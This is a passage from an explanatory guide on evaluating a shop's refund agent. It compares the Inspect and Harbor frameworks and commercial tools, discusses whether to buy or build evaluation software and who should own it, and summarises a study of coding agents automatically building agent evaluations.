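| Running trials | Containers, parallel runs, limits on time and cost | A connection to its own agent |
| Recording and viewing trajectories | Logs, standard file formats, viewers | A rule on which customer data to remove |
| Statistics | Averages and standard errors | The smallest gain or loss that matters |
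| Environment | Empty containers | Copies of its order, payment and ticket systems |
| Tasks and success criteria | Templates and public examples | Real requests, the policy and its exceptions |
| Failure types | General lists | The specific types and their repairs |
| Costs of errors | None | The harm done by each kind of mistake |

Inspect is an open framework from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It divides an evaluation into a dataset of test cases, a solver that attempts them and a scorer that grades the result. The solver can be a single model call or a complete agent, including outside products such as Claude Code. Inspect can run the agent in a container, stop it at a set number of messages or a set cost, calculate standard errors and display each trajectory. It also includes over 200 existing benchmarks, which the shop could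 use to check its setup.

The shop still needs to check default settings. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another model. The shop should also check whether any tool calculates the standard error as if five trials of one task were five separate tasks.

Isolation matters more for an agent that runs code than for one that only issues refunds. The UK AI Security Institute offers a toolkit for Inspect that separately controls which tools a model can use, whether it can reach the host computer, and what it can contact over the network.

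The team behind Terminal-Bench built Harbor after users began adapting that benchmark for their own evaluations and managing many containerised tasks proved hard. In Harbor's *Core Concepts*, a task is a folder with an instruction, a container environment and a test script. Harbor can run dozens of trials at once on rented cloud machines, because most trials spend their time waiting for the model. It saves trajectories in a standard format and can run both well-known agents and a company's own.

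Harbor is better suited to agents that work in a computer terminal than to the shop's. Its roadmap still lists evaluating multi-turn conversations as unfinished, although the software already has settings for a simulated user. Turning a live agent's saved state into a task is also listed as unfinished, so the shop would have to build that part of its production loop itself.

Companies can also buy commercial products. Anthropic names Braintrust and LangSmith, which combine tests before release with monitoring of the live agent. It also names Langfuse, an open-source alternative that a company can run on its own computers if its data must not leave them.

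### Buying, building or mixing

The argument for buying is that building infrastructure takes a lot of work, as METR's delays show, and a company learns nothing about its own agent by doing it. An engineer at the shop who spends a month building a trajectory viewer could have spent that month reading trajectories.

A company may need to build its own evaluation because ready-made tests may measure the wrong thing. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models, so Cursor built its own set. One of its tasks is an error report followed by "fix", because engineers write such requests. This is a strong reason to write one's own tasks, but it has little bearing on who should write the software that runs them. A company might still write that software if its agent depends on unusual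 private systems, or if it has so few tasks that a short script will do.

Most companies should therefore write their own tasks and run them on existing software. The main risk is that a supplier changes its prices or closes and the tasks don't work anywhere else. Writing tasks in an open format reduces this risk. For example, NVIDIA's evaluation software can run tasks in Harbor's format. The shop should keep its tasks, graders and labelled trajectories in its own files, and test that it can export them before signing a contract. *Hidden Technical Debt* points out that keeping tasks separate from the software that runs them also makes it easier to tell why a score changed, since otherwise a new model and a new harness can affect it at the same time.

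Someone must also be responsible for the evaluation. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it worked best to have a central team maintain the infrastructure while product teams and experts in each field write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. It encourages product managers and even salespeople to submit tasks, with help from a coding agent. This is one company's experience, and few companies have a team to spare. At Cursor, a single engineer, Nate Schmidt, maintains the benchmark.

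At the shop, one engineer could be responsible for the harness and the head of refunds for the success criteria. The head of refunds learns of policy changes first, so no policy change should take effect until they have reviewed the tasks that depend on it. If the engineer were responsible for both, the tasks would probably become outdated as the policy changed.

### How much of the work models can take over

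Coding agents can now do part of this work. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents design and program evaluations. Each method had to build two evaluations for each of 20 agents, including a hotel search and a trip planner, for a total of 40. For each agent, one request was general and the other named something to measure, such as whether the agent extracted medical terms correctly.

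The researchers built EvalAgent by giving the coding agent Claude Code instructions for each stage of the work, reusable pieces of code, and access to current documentation. They compared it with four simpler methods using Eval@1, the share of evaluations that run without errors and produce meaningful results the first time. An evaluation fails if it gives every trial the same score or runs on made-up data.

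| Method | Eval@1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Eval@1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Claude Code, with the agent's source code only | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Code, with source code and trajectories | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| The same, but with a written plan first | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| EvalAgent | 65.0% | 62.5% |

With Sonnet, EvalAgent succeeded on only two more jobs than the method given just the source code. But Zhou and colleagues report that some of the source-code method's successes came from tests on placeholder data, not on the agent's real behaviour. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's work to the plan-first method's in 79.5% of judgements and rated the two as tied in 10.5%.

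The simpler methods often produced long programs that measured little. The plan-first method's programs averaged 1,902 lines of code, compared with 289 for EvalAgent's. For the trip planner, its program searched itineraries for 30 verbs, so a note that a museum was closed scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. In another case, the plan called for expert ratings from 1 to 5, but the program only looked for keywords.

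EvalAgent's remaining failures look easy to fix. Nine of its 14 failures with Sonnet had the same small programming error, and correcting it would raise the success rate from 65% to an estimated 87.5%. Without current documentation, the rate fell to 20%, mostly because EvalAgent used outdated model names. Both models tested date from 2025, so current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

The study's main limitation is that Eval@1 doesn't check whether the verdicts are right, and a better model won't change that. A program could run without errors, give different scores to different trials and still wrongly pass refunds of the list price. The experts judged the plans and the code but did not compare the verdicts with labels from people who know each agent's work. The study also used trajectories collected in advance, so it did not test whether a model can build a realistic copy of a payment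 service or choose tasks that resemble customers' requests.

A model can draft tasks, invent customer records, suggest critical steps and write the shop's grading code. Employees have to check all of this work and still decide what counts as a correct refund and how much each mistake matters. The engineers, not the model, should write the wrong solutions that test the grader. If the same model wrote the agent's prompt and the grader, both may contain the same misreading of the policy, and the grader would then pass the agent's mistakes.
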